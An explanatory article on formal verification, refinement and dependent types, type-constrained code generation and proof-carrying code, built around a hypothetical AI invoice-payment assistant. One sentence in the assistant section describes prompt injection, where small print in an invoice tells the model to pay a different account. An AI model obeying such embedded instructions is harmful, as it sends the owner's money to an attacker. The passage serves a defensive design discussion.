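# Proof-carrying types and verified code in everyday AI software

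## What a formal guarantee is and what everyday AI software is made of

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Researchers began building tools for it in the 1960s. For most of the time since, the work was so slow that only a few critical programs justified it, such as a compiler for aircraft software or the core of an operating system. Language models have made the work faster. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an AI coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken a specialist several months by hand.

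This work produces formal guarantees, which are machine-checked proofs that a program meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. If these guarantees become easy to produce, ordinary applications built on AI models might have them too, so it is worth asking which ones would be useful there.

### Testing and proof

A developer who tests a program runs it on chosen inputs and looks at the results. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, used a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers to show how little this can cover. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of integers, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will meet, so its users need all of them to be right. Testing can reveal that bugs are present, Dijkstra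 concluded, and can never establish that they are absent. (The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that someone can try every one.)

A proof avoids the counting by using the program's structure. One of Dijkstra's examples has two variables, r and dd, that satisfy 0 ≤ r < dd. The program halves dd and then, if dd ≤ r, subtracts dd from r. The relation still holds afterwards, and checking two cases proves this for infinitely many values. After dd is halved, r is less than 2·dd. If dd ≤ r, the subtraction leaves r at least 0 and less than dd. If dd > r, the program doesn't change r, which is already less than dd.

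They settle it if the halving is exact. But a program that works in whole numbers rounds half of 3 down to 1. If it starts with dd = 3 and r = 2, it finishes with both variables equal to 1, which breaks the relation.

*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports a gap of this kind in binary search, one of the best-known programs in computing, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range left to search. Jon Bentley had proved his version correct and tested it before publishing it in a classic textbook. The program finds the middle of a range by adding the two end positions and dividing by two. In a list of a billion or more elements, that sum can exceed 2³¹ − 1, the largest number a signed 32-bit integer can hold, and wrap round to a negative number. The bug went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same fault for about nine years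 before it broke someone's program. In 2008, a reader pointed out that Bloch's first fix for C and C++ relied on an addition whose overflow the C standard leaves undefined.

Bentley's proof assumed mathematical integers, but the program ran on machine integers, which can overflow. Bloch concluded that a program must be tested even if it has been proved correct. A narrower conclusion is that a proof covers all inputs, but only for the program as the proof describes it. A tool that modelled 32-bit arithmetic would have required a proof that the sum cannot overflow.

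### The parts of a guarantee

Shao's *Certified Software* breaks a guarantee into a program, a specification, a proof and a proof checker. Suppose the program is a function that approves or refuses a payment, given its amount and the total already spent today. The specification is a precise logical statement of what the program must or must not do. In this example, it states that whenever the function approves a payment, the amount and the total already spent add up to at most 5,000. The proof is a chain of steps from the text of the function to that statement, each justified by a rule of logic. The proof checker is a small program that goes through the finished proof and accepts or rejects it.

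This arrangement means that nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. The checker applies the same test whether the proof took years of skilled work or a few days of a language model's guesses. People still have to trust the checker, the specification, the mathematical description of the machine that runs the program, and anything else that must be right but that nobody has proved. These make up the trusted base, and errors in it do occur.

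The seL4 kernel, a small operating-system core with unlimited access to the hardware, is the clearest example of how far a guarantee "for all inputs" can reach. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Their mathematical model allows programs running on top of seL4 to change anything they can access, in any way. The proof therefore covers all such programs, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious", including ones that attackers have yet to write. It assumes that the C compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct.

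Klein and colleagues also imagine a cynic who objects that such a proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They agree, but reply that the specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people have a better chance of spotting errors in it.

### The tools

Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, systems in which a person or a model writes a proof and a checker verifies each step. They can express almost any property that can be stated mathematically, but the author has to supply much of the proof.

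Dafny and Verus require less of the programmer, who writes down what must be true when a function starts and when it finishes. The tool turns these conditions into proof obligations, logical formulas that must be proved before it accepts the program. It passes them to an SMT solver, which can automatically decide many formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. If the solver can't prove a formula, the programmer adds intermediate steps by hand. Dafny is its own language, while Verus works on programs in Rust, a widely used systems language. Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust* stresses that programmers write Verus specifications and proofs in Rust too.

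A model checker explores the states that a system can reach and looks for one that violates the property. It needs little human help and can show the steps that led to any violation it finds. But most software has an enormous or unlimited number of states, so many model checkers for code search only up to a fixed number of steps. Klein and colleagues preferred a proof assistant for seL4 because proof assistants have no such limit.

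### What proof used to cost

Proving seL4's 8,700 lines of C code correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Of those person-years, 11 went into the proof itself and 9 into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, so proving it took about nine times as much effort as building it. Much of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the system's data that every operation must preserve. Many of these invariants depend on one another.

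*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, lists 160 bugs in the kernel's C code. Verification found 144 of them, and earlier testing and student projects found the other 16. This split somewhat overstates the advantage of proof over testing, because the testing was what a research group does before its main work begins and was not comparable to a commercial test campaign.

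CompCert, the other standard example, is a compiler that translates C programs into the instructions of a particular processor. Its developers proved that the translated program behaves only in ways that the source program permits. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* puts the proof at 100,000 lines of Coq and six person-years. The compiler works in 20 passes, and the developers proved the translation passes one at a time, then combined the proofs. Their theorem does not protect against faults in the C program. If the source writes to the third element of a two-element array, the C standard permits any outcome, and the compiled program may overwrite something important or continue running normally. CompCert is nevertheless used in industry. According to the CompCert project, it qualified in March 2026 for use on an avionics computer of the ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

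Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that seL4 took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code, and guesses that a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the bugs were expected to cost less than the proof that would remove them, and users bore much of the cost of the bugs anyway. This seems to be the right explanation for why formal verification stayed rare, and it implies that verification should spread as proofs become cheaper.

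### Verified code in ordinary products

Some verified code is already in wider use, first in cryptography and mostly where users never see it. Mozilla (2017) announced that it was bringing parts of HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library, into the Firefox browser's security engine. The programme notes for the OpenSSL Conference's *High-Assurance Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) also list Chrome and Linux as adopters of verified cryptographic code, and slides from the OpenSSL Conference's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* add the programming language Python.

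In May 2026 Apple published proofs for two algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both algorithms are part of corecrypto, a library used on more than 2.5 billion devices. The work took over 50,000 proof steps and exposed a missing step in an early version of one algorithm, which in rare cases could have produced wrong output that no existing test would have caught. Apple assumed that the compiler was correct. One of its tools could not handle every possible message length for the same algorithm, so Apple relied on conventional tests there.

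Access-policy engines, which decide whether a given user may perform a given action, are a second group. The engine at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, handles more than a billion such requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes a four-year rewrite of the engine in Dafny, with 11,570 lines of specification and proof for 2,751 lines of implementation. That is about four lines to one, compared with 23 to one for seL4. The lower ratio is partly due to the SMT solver, and must also be partly due to the problem, since a function that evaluates policies is easier to verify than an operating system.

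They proved, among other properties, that the engine refuses a request if any policy forbids it, even if other policies allow it. They also ran the new engine silently beside the old one on live traffic, and found corner cases where the specification did not match the old engine's behavior. They tested eight successive versions this way. The last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, and AWS switched to it in 2024.

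Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, has weaker assurance. Its developers proved properties of a model written in Lean, about a tenth the size of the production code. They wrote the production code separately in Rust and, according to the makers of Lean, compare the two on millions of random inputs. The proofs apply only to the model, and the developers use testing to check whether the code that customers run behaves the same way.

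The newest large example is lower in the software stack. A hypervisor divides one physical computer among many customers' virtual machines, and AWS has verified the component of its hypervisor that keeps those customers apart. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs. The component became generally available in 2026 on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proofs so far cover the core operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

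All of these programs are small relative to what they protect, and very many people depend on each of them. Most also had a written description of correct behaviour, such as a published standard or public documentation, before anyone tried to prove them correct. An application built around a language model usually has no such description.

### The invoice assistant

A small business might use an assistant that reads invoices with a language model and pays them through a bank's API. The owner allows it to pay only approved payees and to spend at most 5,000 euros a day.

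Its developers themselves wrote the ordinary code that fetches the mail, stores the list of payees, adds up the day's payments and builds each payment order. This code uses libraries written by other people to read PDF files and encrypt connections. Libraries are often far larger than the application that uses them. Below both is the runtime, which includes the interpreter or other machinery that executes the program, the operating system and, in a rented data centre, a hypervisor. If the developers chose Python and a Graviton5 machine, the assistant already relies on some verified code that they may not know about.

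The language model is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training. Nobody wrote its rule for picking the total out of a page of figures, and a new layout may lead it to pick the wrong figure. It often runs on another company's servers, and that company may replace it with a newer version.

The developers also give the model tools, which are functions the program can run for it, such as looking up a past invoice or making a payment. The model only produces text that names a tool and supplies the details. Ordinary code reads this text and acts on it, so every payment passes through code that somebody could, in principle, inspect.

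The last part is outside data, especially the invoices, which anyone who knows the address can send. The model receives the invoice and the developers' instructions as one stretch of text, so an instruction in the invoice's small print to pay a different account may influence the model.

An owner who thought the matter through would probably want the following:

- Every payment goes to an account on the approved list.
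- The assistant's payments on any one day add up to no more than 5,000 euros.
- Only the owner can change the list or the limit.
- The assistant pays each invoice at most once, even if the supplier sends it twice or the program crashes halfway through a payment.
- The payee and the amount in the payment order match those on the invoice.
- The invoice is genuine, and the business ordered and received what it describes.
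- Nothing written in an invoice can make the assistant do anything except consider paying that invoice.
- Bank credentials go only to the bank, and the contents of invoices go only to services that the owner has agreed to.
- A damaged or malicious file cannot crash the assistant or make it hang.
- Every valid invoice is either paid by its due date or brought to the owner's attention in time.
- For each payment, the owner can find out later which invoice led to it.

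These wishes are largely independent. For example, a payment of 4,900 euros to an approved supplier complies with both of the owner's rules, but the owner still loses the money if the goods never arrive.

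## How types state properties and check them

Programmers write a small specification whenever they declare a type. A type describes a set of values and what a program may do with them. A type checker reads the program before it runs and rejects it if any operation might receive a value of the wrong type. The type of the payment function can include the first two wishes on the owner's list, an approved payee and a daily limit, but how precisely it can state them depends on what the language's types can express.

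### Simple types

In most typed languages, a type names a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a bank account. A payment function in Java might look like this:

```java
void pay(Account payee, int euros) { /* ... */ }

pay(acme, "900");   // error: String cannot be converted to int
pay(acme, -900);    // accepted
```

The checker works out the type of each argument and compares it with the type in the function's declaration. Because it never runs the program, it rejects some programs that would run without errors. For example, the Java compiler rejects a line that stores text in a number variable, even if that line can never run.

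In return, the programmer gets a theorem that covers every program the checker accepts. Leroy (2022), in *Typing and security*, traces it to Robin Milner, who wrote in 1978 that a well-typed program cannot "go wrong". Going wrong means reaching a nonsensical operation, such as using the number 1 as a function. The standard proof shows that a well-typed program either has finished or can take another step, and that it keeps the same type after each step, so it never gets stuck. A well-typed program can still fail in ordinary ways. For example, division by zero usually stops a program with an error message, which doesn't count as going wrong in Milner's sense.

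Many bugs get past simple types. *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020) mentions a date whose day, month and year are all integers but whose day does not exist in that month, and a sorting function that returns a list in the wrong order.

Simple types can guarantee more when the programmer hides how their values are made. Leroy gives the example of a set of permissions whose representation only one module can see, so other code can get such a set only through that module's functions. The invoice assistant could have a type `ApprovedPayee` and a single function that creates its values after looking up the account in the owner's list. Any code that receives an `ApprovedPayee` can then rely on that lookup having happened. Capability types for AI agents use the same technique. It works only if the language enforces the hiding. Leroy points out that a similar declaration in Standard ML leaves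 the representation visible, so other code can build its own set of permissions.

### Ownership

Simple types don't limit how often a program uses a value. In Rust, every value has one owner, and passing a value to a function normally hands over ownership:

```rust
fn send(order: PaymentOrder) { /* ... */ }

send(order);
send(order);   // error: use of moved value: `order`
```

The compiler tracks the owner of each value through the code. A function can borrow a value temporarily. Several functions may read a value at the same time, but while one function has permission to change it, no other code can read or change it.

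These rules exist mainly to stop programs from using memory they have already released, a bug that attackers can exploit to read or change other data. The rules can also protect messages passed between threads. In one of Leroy's examples, one thread passes a message to another without copying it. The sender loses ownership of the message when it sends it, so it cannot alter the message after the receiver has checked it.

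In the assistant, ownership prevents the program from sending the same order twice, provided the developers haven't made orders copyable. If the assistant restarts after a crash, it can still build a second order for the same invoice, because the compiler only tracks values within one run. Rust also lets a program drop an order without sending it. Linear types are stricter and require the program to use each value exactly once.

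*The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (Ferdowsi, 2023) reviews studies of Rust's rules and finds that the rules are hard to learn and that people often cite them as a barrier to adopting the language. Language models also make mistakes with them. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote a function that takes a reference to a message's header, deletes the header from the message, and then reads the reference. Rust refuses to compile the function because the deletion changes text that the reference still points to. Copying the header first solves the problem.

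### Refinement types

A refinement type narrows an ordinary type with a condition. Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky (2026), in *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala*, added such types to a prototype of the Scala 3 compiler. In their notation, the negative payment no longer gets through:

```scala
type Positive = {v: Int with v > 0}

val a: Positive = 900    // obligation: 900 > 0
val b: Positive = -900   // obligation: -900 > 0, which is false
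```

When the value is unknown, the obligation is an implication. Suppose a function receives an integer x greater than 10 and passes it on where the program needs a `Positive`. The checker must prove that x > 10 implies x > 0 for every integer x. It usually gives this to an SMT solver, which looks for an x that is greater than 10 but not greater than 0. If no such x exists, the obligation holds.

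If the solver finds such a value, that value is a counterexample. For example, a function that reads the last element of an array, at position length − 1, passes the check only if that position always exists. The solver can return an array of length 0, for which the position is −1. The programmer can then either test for an empty array or narrow the function's type to accept only non-empty arrays.

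Conditions can relate several values. In Bovel and colleagues' list library, joining a list of length m to one of length n gives a list of length m + n, and a function that pairs up the elements of two lists accepts only lists of equal length. The programmer writes these conditions in function types, and the checker works out most of the intermediate steps.

### Dependent types, and proofs as programs

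A dependent type can mention values and state any property that the logic can express. In Lean, a list whose type records its length looks like this:

```lean
inductive Vec (α : Type) : Nat → Type where
  | nil  : Vec α 0
  | cons : {n : Nat} → α → Vec α n → Vec α (n + 1)

def first {α : Type} {n : Nat} : Vec α (n + 1) → α
  | .cons x _ => x
```

The definition gives two ways to make a list. `nil` is the empty list, with length 0, and `cons` puts one element in front of a list of length n to make a list of length n + 1. The function `first` returns the first element and has no case for an empty list, which it doesn't need because its input has length n + 1, and that can't be 0 for any natural number n.

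To compare two types, Lean may have to calculate with the values inside them. It accepts a list of length n + 0 as a list of length n because n + 0 reduces to n by the definition of addition. The definition does not reduce 0 + n when n is unknown, so the programmer has to prove by induction that it equals n. Much of the extra work in dependently typed programming is proving facts like this, which are obvious to a person but which the checker can't establish by calculation alone.

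Types this expressive can serve as mathematical statements, with programs as their proofs. This is the Curry–Howard correspondence, named after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard:

| Statement | Type | A proof of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | pairs | a proof of A together with a proof of B |
| A implies B | functions from A to B | a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
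| P(n) for every n | functions whose result type depends on n | a program that turns any n into a proof of P(n) |
| false | a type with no values | none exists |

For example, a function that joins two lists might have the type `Vec α m → Vec α n → Vec α (m + n)`. As a statement, this type means that from any list of length m and any list of length n, one can construct a list of length m + n. The function is a proof of this statement because it constructs that list. Applying a function to an argument corresponds to the logical step from "A implies B" and "A" to "B", so checking a proof means checking the types of a program.

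A sorting function can return its result together with a proof:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Int) :
    { ys : List Int // Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs } := ...
```

Given the list 3, 1, 2, the sorting function returns a pair consisting of the list 1, 2, 3 and a proof that includes the facts 1 ≤ 2 and 2 ≤ 3. `Perm ys xs` means that the two lists have the same elements, each the same number of times. Without this condition, a function that always returned the empty list would satisfy the type, because an empty list is sorted. The programmer has to prove both conditions for every input, for instance by showing that each insertion into a sorted list leaves it sorted.

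Lean also requires functions that serve as proofs to terminate. A function that calls itself forever never returns anything, so a checker without this rule could accept any result type for it, including the type of proofs of "false". The system that Bovel and colleagues describe doesn't have this rule. An endless computation may have an impossible type there, but any code that relies on its result waits for it and so never runs. They point out that this would fail if the compiler removed the computation and kept the conclusion. Lean needs the rule because it removes proofs from the compiled program.

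### The payment function

In Lean, the assistant's payment function can require proofs as arguments:

```lean
def pay (left amount : Int) (payee : Account)
    (known : payee ∈ approved)
    (fits  : 0 < amount ∧ amount ≤ left) : IO Unit := ...
```

Here `left` is what remains of the day's allowance and `approved` is the owner's list. `known` is a proof that the payee is on the list, and `fits` is a proof that the amount is above zero and within the allowance. Suppose 1,200 euros are left. A call to pay 900 euros needs proofs of 0 < 900 and 900 ≤ 1,200, and Lean can find both by calculation. A call to pay 1,500 euros needs a proof of 1,500 ≤ 1,200. This is false, so no proof exists and the program doesn't compile.

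The real assistant learns the amount only when an invoice arrives, long after compilation. In that case a test supplies the proof:

```lean
if h : payee ∈ approved ∧ 0 < amount ∧ amount ≤ left then
  pay left amount payee h.1 h.2
else
  askOwner payee amount
```

Inside the first branch, `h` is a proof that the condition holds, and `h.1` and `h.2` are the two parts that `pay` needs. For an invoice of 1,500 euros, the program takes the second branch and asks the owner. The amount is unknown at compile time, but the compiler checks that the program can reach `pay` only if the test succeeds. If a developer deletes the test, the program no longer compiles. Refinement checkers provide the same guarantee without a named proof by assuming the condition inside the branch. The Scala prototype can also insert a run-time test when the programmer requests one.

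A payment of 900 euros to an approved payee on a forged invoice passes, because the function's type includes nothing about the invoice. The developers could add a proof that the invoice is genuine as a further argument. But the program would have to produce that proof, and no calculation on a PDF file can establish that the business ordered the goods. The developers would have to assume that it did or get confirmation from a person.

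This type still allows a caller to pass 1,200 as `left` twice and make two payments of 900 euros, because each payment meets the condition. The developers could prevent this by making the allowance an owned value. `pay` would consume it and return a smaller one, so the program could never spend from the old one again. As with `ApprovedPayee`, only one module should be able to create an allowance, or a caller could make up a larger one.

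This combination of ownership and refinement solves a general problem. A condition about data that can change may stop being true after the checker has established it. Bovel and colleagues avoid this by forbidding conditions that mention changeable variables. They note that refinement checkers for Rust can instead rely on ownership, which ensures that no other code changes the data.

### What stronger types cost

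No algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers, so a checker that accepts arbitrary conditions will sometimes fail to give an answer. Jhala and Vazou avoid this by restricting conditions to a logic that a solver can always decide. The logic covers addition, comparison, "and", "or" and "not", and treats every other operation as an unknown function that gives equal results for equal inputs. For example, if an invoice total is a variable quantity times a variable price, the solver can use the fact that the same quantity and price give the same total, but not that a positive quantity and a positive price give a positive total. Dafny allows richer conditions and relies on the solver's heuristics, which can fail for reasons that are hard for the programmer to see.

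Even a decidable condition can take too long to check. Liquid Haskell adds *refinement types* to Haskell, and *LWeb* (2019), which used it to verify a security library for web applications, reports that Liquid Haskell's main disadvantage was its checking times. Writing a test as `x, y` instead of the equivalent `x && y` made the intermediate code grow exponentially. Much of the checking time can also be spent outside the solver. In *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025), one example took three minutes to check, and solver queries accounted for only 11 seconds of this.

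The programmer also has to write the conditions and keep them up to date. In Liquid Haskell, the conditions go in special comments that a separate tool reads. Bovel and colleagues cite a study in which one Liquid Haskell user said, "It's sort of like you're doing two things at once". Their Scala design avoids this by putting the conditions in ordinary types. It still infers plain types such as `Int` by default, because Scala uses types to choose between versions of a function, and more precise types could change how existing programs behave or stop them compiling. With dependent types, the programmer must often write the proofs as well.

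### Escape hatches

Almost every practical language lets programmers bypass its type checker. A cast tells the compiler to treat a value as having a certain type. In TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, an assistant might read the model's reply like this:

```typescript
const invoice = JSON.parse(reply) as Invoice;
```

The compiler now treats `invoice` as an `Invoice`, but no code has checked the model's reply. If the model left out the amount, the program will detect the error later or not at all. Foreign code raises the same problem. When a program calls a library written in C, its compiler accepts the declared types of the library's functions without checking them against the library's code.

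Python's type hints are weaker still, because the interpreter doesn't enforce them:

```python
def pay(payee: str, euros: int) -> None: ...

pay("Acme", "900")   # Python runs this; the checker Mypy reports it
```

Developers have to run a separate tool to check Python type hints. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which a model writes the hints, Mypy checks them, and the model fixes the errors Mypy reports. If a program passes, its hints are consistent with each other, but data from outside the program can still have any type at runtime.

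Some gaps are in the checkers themselves. The Scala prototype assumes that functions used in conditions have no side effects and always terminate, and it doesn't warn when either assumption is false. Proof checkers have had flaws too. All of these are part of the trusted base. A developer who wants to know what a typed program guarantees should therefore search it for casts, foreign calls and unchecked assumptions.

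### Models that can write only well-typed code

A language model writes code one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Type-constrained decoding checks each proposed token and discards any that would make it impossible to complete a well-typed program. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) implements this for a subset of TypeScript. Among the compilation errors from the models tested, 94% were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors.

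In one example, the program so far ends with `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` needs text, but `num` is a number. An ordinary type checker can't help because it works only on finished programs. The constrainer searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that lead from one type to another. It finds that `.toString()` leads from a number to text, so it allows the model to continue that way. It rejects `, 10)`, which CodeLlama 34B would otherwise have written, because that would pass a number to `parseInt`.

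Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short programming tasks. Type constraints cut the number of new programs that failed to compile by 75% on one set and 56% on the other. Perfect syntax constraints would have cut it by only 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms, and by 37% when the task was to repair a program that didn't compile. With type constraints, the typical program took 39% to 52% longer to generate.

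Those results come from using the constrainer only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile, because it doesn't support all of TypeScript. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same constrainer from the start, and in almost every setting the models wrote fewer correct programs than they did without it. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, constraints lowered the share of correct programs from 82.3% to 72.3% on one set of tasks.

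The constrainer would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs that the smallest model wrote and TypeScript accepted. One of them called a function, `isPalindrome`, that was defined further down, which TypeScript allows and the constrainer doesn't. Under constraints, the model wrote `is` and could only continue with the name of an existing function, so it wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers.

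Biagiola and colleagues then tested the configuration format TOML, whose syntax is simple enough for a constrainer to cover completely. Complete constraints raised a 2-billion-parameter model's exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1%, but made no difference to an 80-billion-parameter model, which scored 62.5% either way. When the constraints forbade the optional space before the equals sign, the larger model's score fell to 1.9%. Constraints therefore seem most useful for small models and simple languages, and a constrainer that rejects valid code can do more harm than the errors it prevents.

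Covering a full programming language is much harder. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChopChop* that it is undecidable in general whether a partial program has a valid completion, even when every finished program is easy to check. Constrainers therefore have to approximate, and they can also intervene too late. In one example from the paper, a model declares a variable as constant and tries to change it several lines later. The constrainer blocks the change, but the model can't go back to the declaration. In such cases, the model often fills the rest of the program with spaces or comments.

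A constrainer is also part of the trusted base. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, a decoder that enforces only syntax allows exactly the prefixes that can still be completed into valid text. The TypeScript constrainer has no comparable proof, though its developers checked it with about 400 tests.

Type-constrained decoding also needs access to a model's token probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest models don't provide. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built a tool for Rust that works without them. It fills the gaps in a half-written program with placeholders that fit any type, then runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the model gets the error message and starts again. The tool may catch an error late, so it guarantees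 less than type-constrained decoding, but it is designed never to reject a program that could still compile.

One study tested seven models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, on two demanding Rust tasks. Without feedback, 65.9% of programs failed to compile. Compiler messages after each complete attempt reduced this to 20.7%, and messages during writing reduced it to 13.1%. Most of the gain thus came from running the ordinary compiler after each complete attempt.

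A more radical design uses the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a constructive proof that a well-typed program exists contains such a program. In *TyFlow*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to build this proof. At each step the model chooses a typing rule, such as the one for applying a function to an argument, and each choice fixes part of the program. The finished program is therefore well typed, at least under the rules the researchers implemented. More of these programs passed their tests than programs the models wrote as plain text.

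All of these systems enforce the types of existing languages, which are far weaker than the type of `pay`. To constrain a model writing a call to `pay`, a decoder would have to determine after every token whether the code so far could still be completed with a proof that the amount fits the allowance. This can be as hard as finding the proof. For types this strong, it is more practical to let the model finish the program and its proofs, and then check them.

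## How a proof travels with the code

People usually run code that somebody else wrote. The invoice assistant's developers, for example, download the library that reads PDF files, and they trust it mainly because of where it came from. Proof-carrying code replaces this trust with a check. The producer delivers the code with a proof that it is safe, and the receiver checks the proof before running the code.

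*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) developed the idea for code that runs inside an operating system. Its main example was the packet filter, a small routine that an application gives the operating system to select the network packets the application needs. The filter has to be fast because it runs on every incoming packet, and a stray write from it could corrupt the whole system.

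### From policy to proof

The receiver first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that turns any program into a proof obligation, the rules of logic a proof may use, and a precondition stating what the receiver guarantees when it starts the program.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the operating system keeps a table in which each entry has a tag followed by a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Register `r0` holds the address of the entry. In simplified notation, this program adds 1 to the data if the tag allows it:

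```
r1 = r0 + 8            // address of the data
r0 = memory[r0 + 8]    // read the data
r2 = memory[r1 - 8]    // read the tag
r0 = r0 + 1
if r2 == 0 goto end
memory[r1] = r0        // write the data
end: return
```

The procedure works backwards from the last line. For each read or write, it adds the requirement that the address is readable or writable. For a test, it makes the outcome an assumption of whatever follows. For an assignment, it replaces the register with the expression assigned to it. At the top of the program, it arrives at this obligation:

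```
for every r0 and every memory that satisfy the precondition:
  readable(r0 + 8)
  and readable(r0 + 8 - 8)
  and (memory[r0 + 8 - 8] ≠ 0 implies writable(r0 + 8))
```

The precondition guarantees that both words are readable, and that the data is writable if the tag at `r0` is not zero. The proof still has to show that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. On a machine whose numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, this holds only if r0 is between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the precondition includes that fact and the proof has to use it. Bentley's proof of binary search was wrong because it missed this kind of detail.

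The producer proves the obligation and packs the proof with the machine code. The receiver recomputes the obligation from the code that arrived and checks that the proof establishes exactly that obligation. It can then run the code any number of times without further checks. By the Curry–Howard correspondence, checking the proof is a form of type checking, and Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C.

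The producer can use any compiler and any method of finding proofs, because a mistake there leads at worst to a proof the receiver rejects. The receiver has to trust only its own policy, its own checker and the processor's documented behaviour.

### What happens if someone changes the code

Suppose an attacker deletes the line that tests the tag. The obligation now requires the data to be writable whatever the tag is. This doesn't follow from the precondition, so neither the old proof nor any new one can establish it.

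If the attacker instead changes `r0 + 1` to `r0 + 2`, the proof obligation stays the same, so the receiver accepts the altered program. The program still obeys the policy, which covers only memory access, but it writes the wrong number. Tampering therefore either invalidates the proof or leaves the code safe, but only in the sense the policy defines.

A digital signature would expose both changes. But it establishes only where the code came from, and as Necula and Lee point out, a producer can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. A receiver who cares about properties the policy doesn't cover has reason to want both a signature and a proof.

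### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, which guarantees that the filter finishes.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
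| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP and ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. A simple theorem prover found each one in 5 to 10 seconds, although the researchers sometimes had to add facts about arithmetic to it first.

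They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The filters were about ten times as fast as those of the Berkeley Packet Filter, the standard system, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. After 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof.

Most of that gain probably came from running machine code directly, which doesn't require a proof. Software fault isolation also runs machine code, but inserts checks before memory accesses, and the proved filters were only about 25% faster. At that rate, a filter had to process 28,000 packets to make up for the time spent checking its proof. Proofs could in principle cover much more than memory access, but on speed alone they offered little advantage over a method that was far easier to use.

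### Proving the type rules too

A few months later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* applied the method to code that handles pairs and lists from the programming language ML. The policy now needed type rules. Under one rule, if an address holds a pair, the program may read the two words stored there, and each word has the type specified by the pair's type.

Appel and Felty (2000), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, objected that these rules were part of the trusted base. Necula had proved them sound, but in a separate argument that the receiver's checker did not verify. The rules also fixed how values were laid out in memory, so a receiver could in effect accept programs from only one language and one compiler.

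They solved this by defining types instead of assuming rules about them. "Address v holds a pair of an A and a B" means that v and v + 1 are readable, the word at v has type A, and the word at v + 1 has type B. The producer proves the rule about pairs from this definition, as a lemma in higher-order logic, a general logic that also allows statements about properties. A producer who uses another language defines other types and proves other lemmas, but the receiver's checker stays the same.

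Appel and Felty treated the processor in the same way. They described each instruction as a relation between the registers and memory before and after it runs, so the receiver no longer had to trust a procedure for computing obligations. This made the proofs more complicated, but Appel and Felty thought it worthwhile because a bug on the receiver's side can compromise safety, unlike one on the producer's side. Their early version could handle only data that a program never changes after creating it. Researchers now call this approach foundational proof-carrying code.

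### What spread instead

Type checking on arrival is the part of the idea that reached ordinary users. Java programs travel as bytecode, a compact form of the program that includes type information, and the receiving machine checks the types before it runs the code. Since Java 6, compilers have also recorded the types that hold at each jump target. These records are in effect a small proof, which lets the receiver confirm the types in one pass instead of working them out. WebAssembly, a bytecode that browsers run, declares the types of its functions and blocks for the same purpose.

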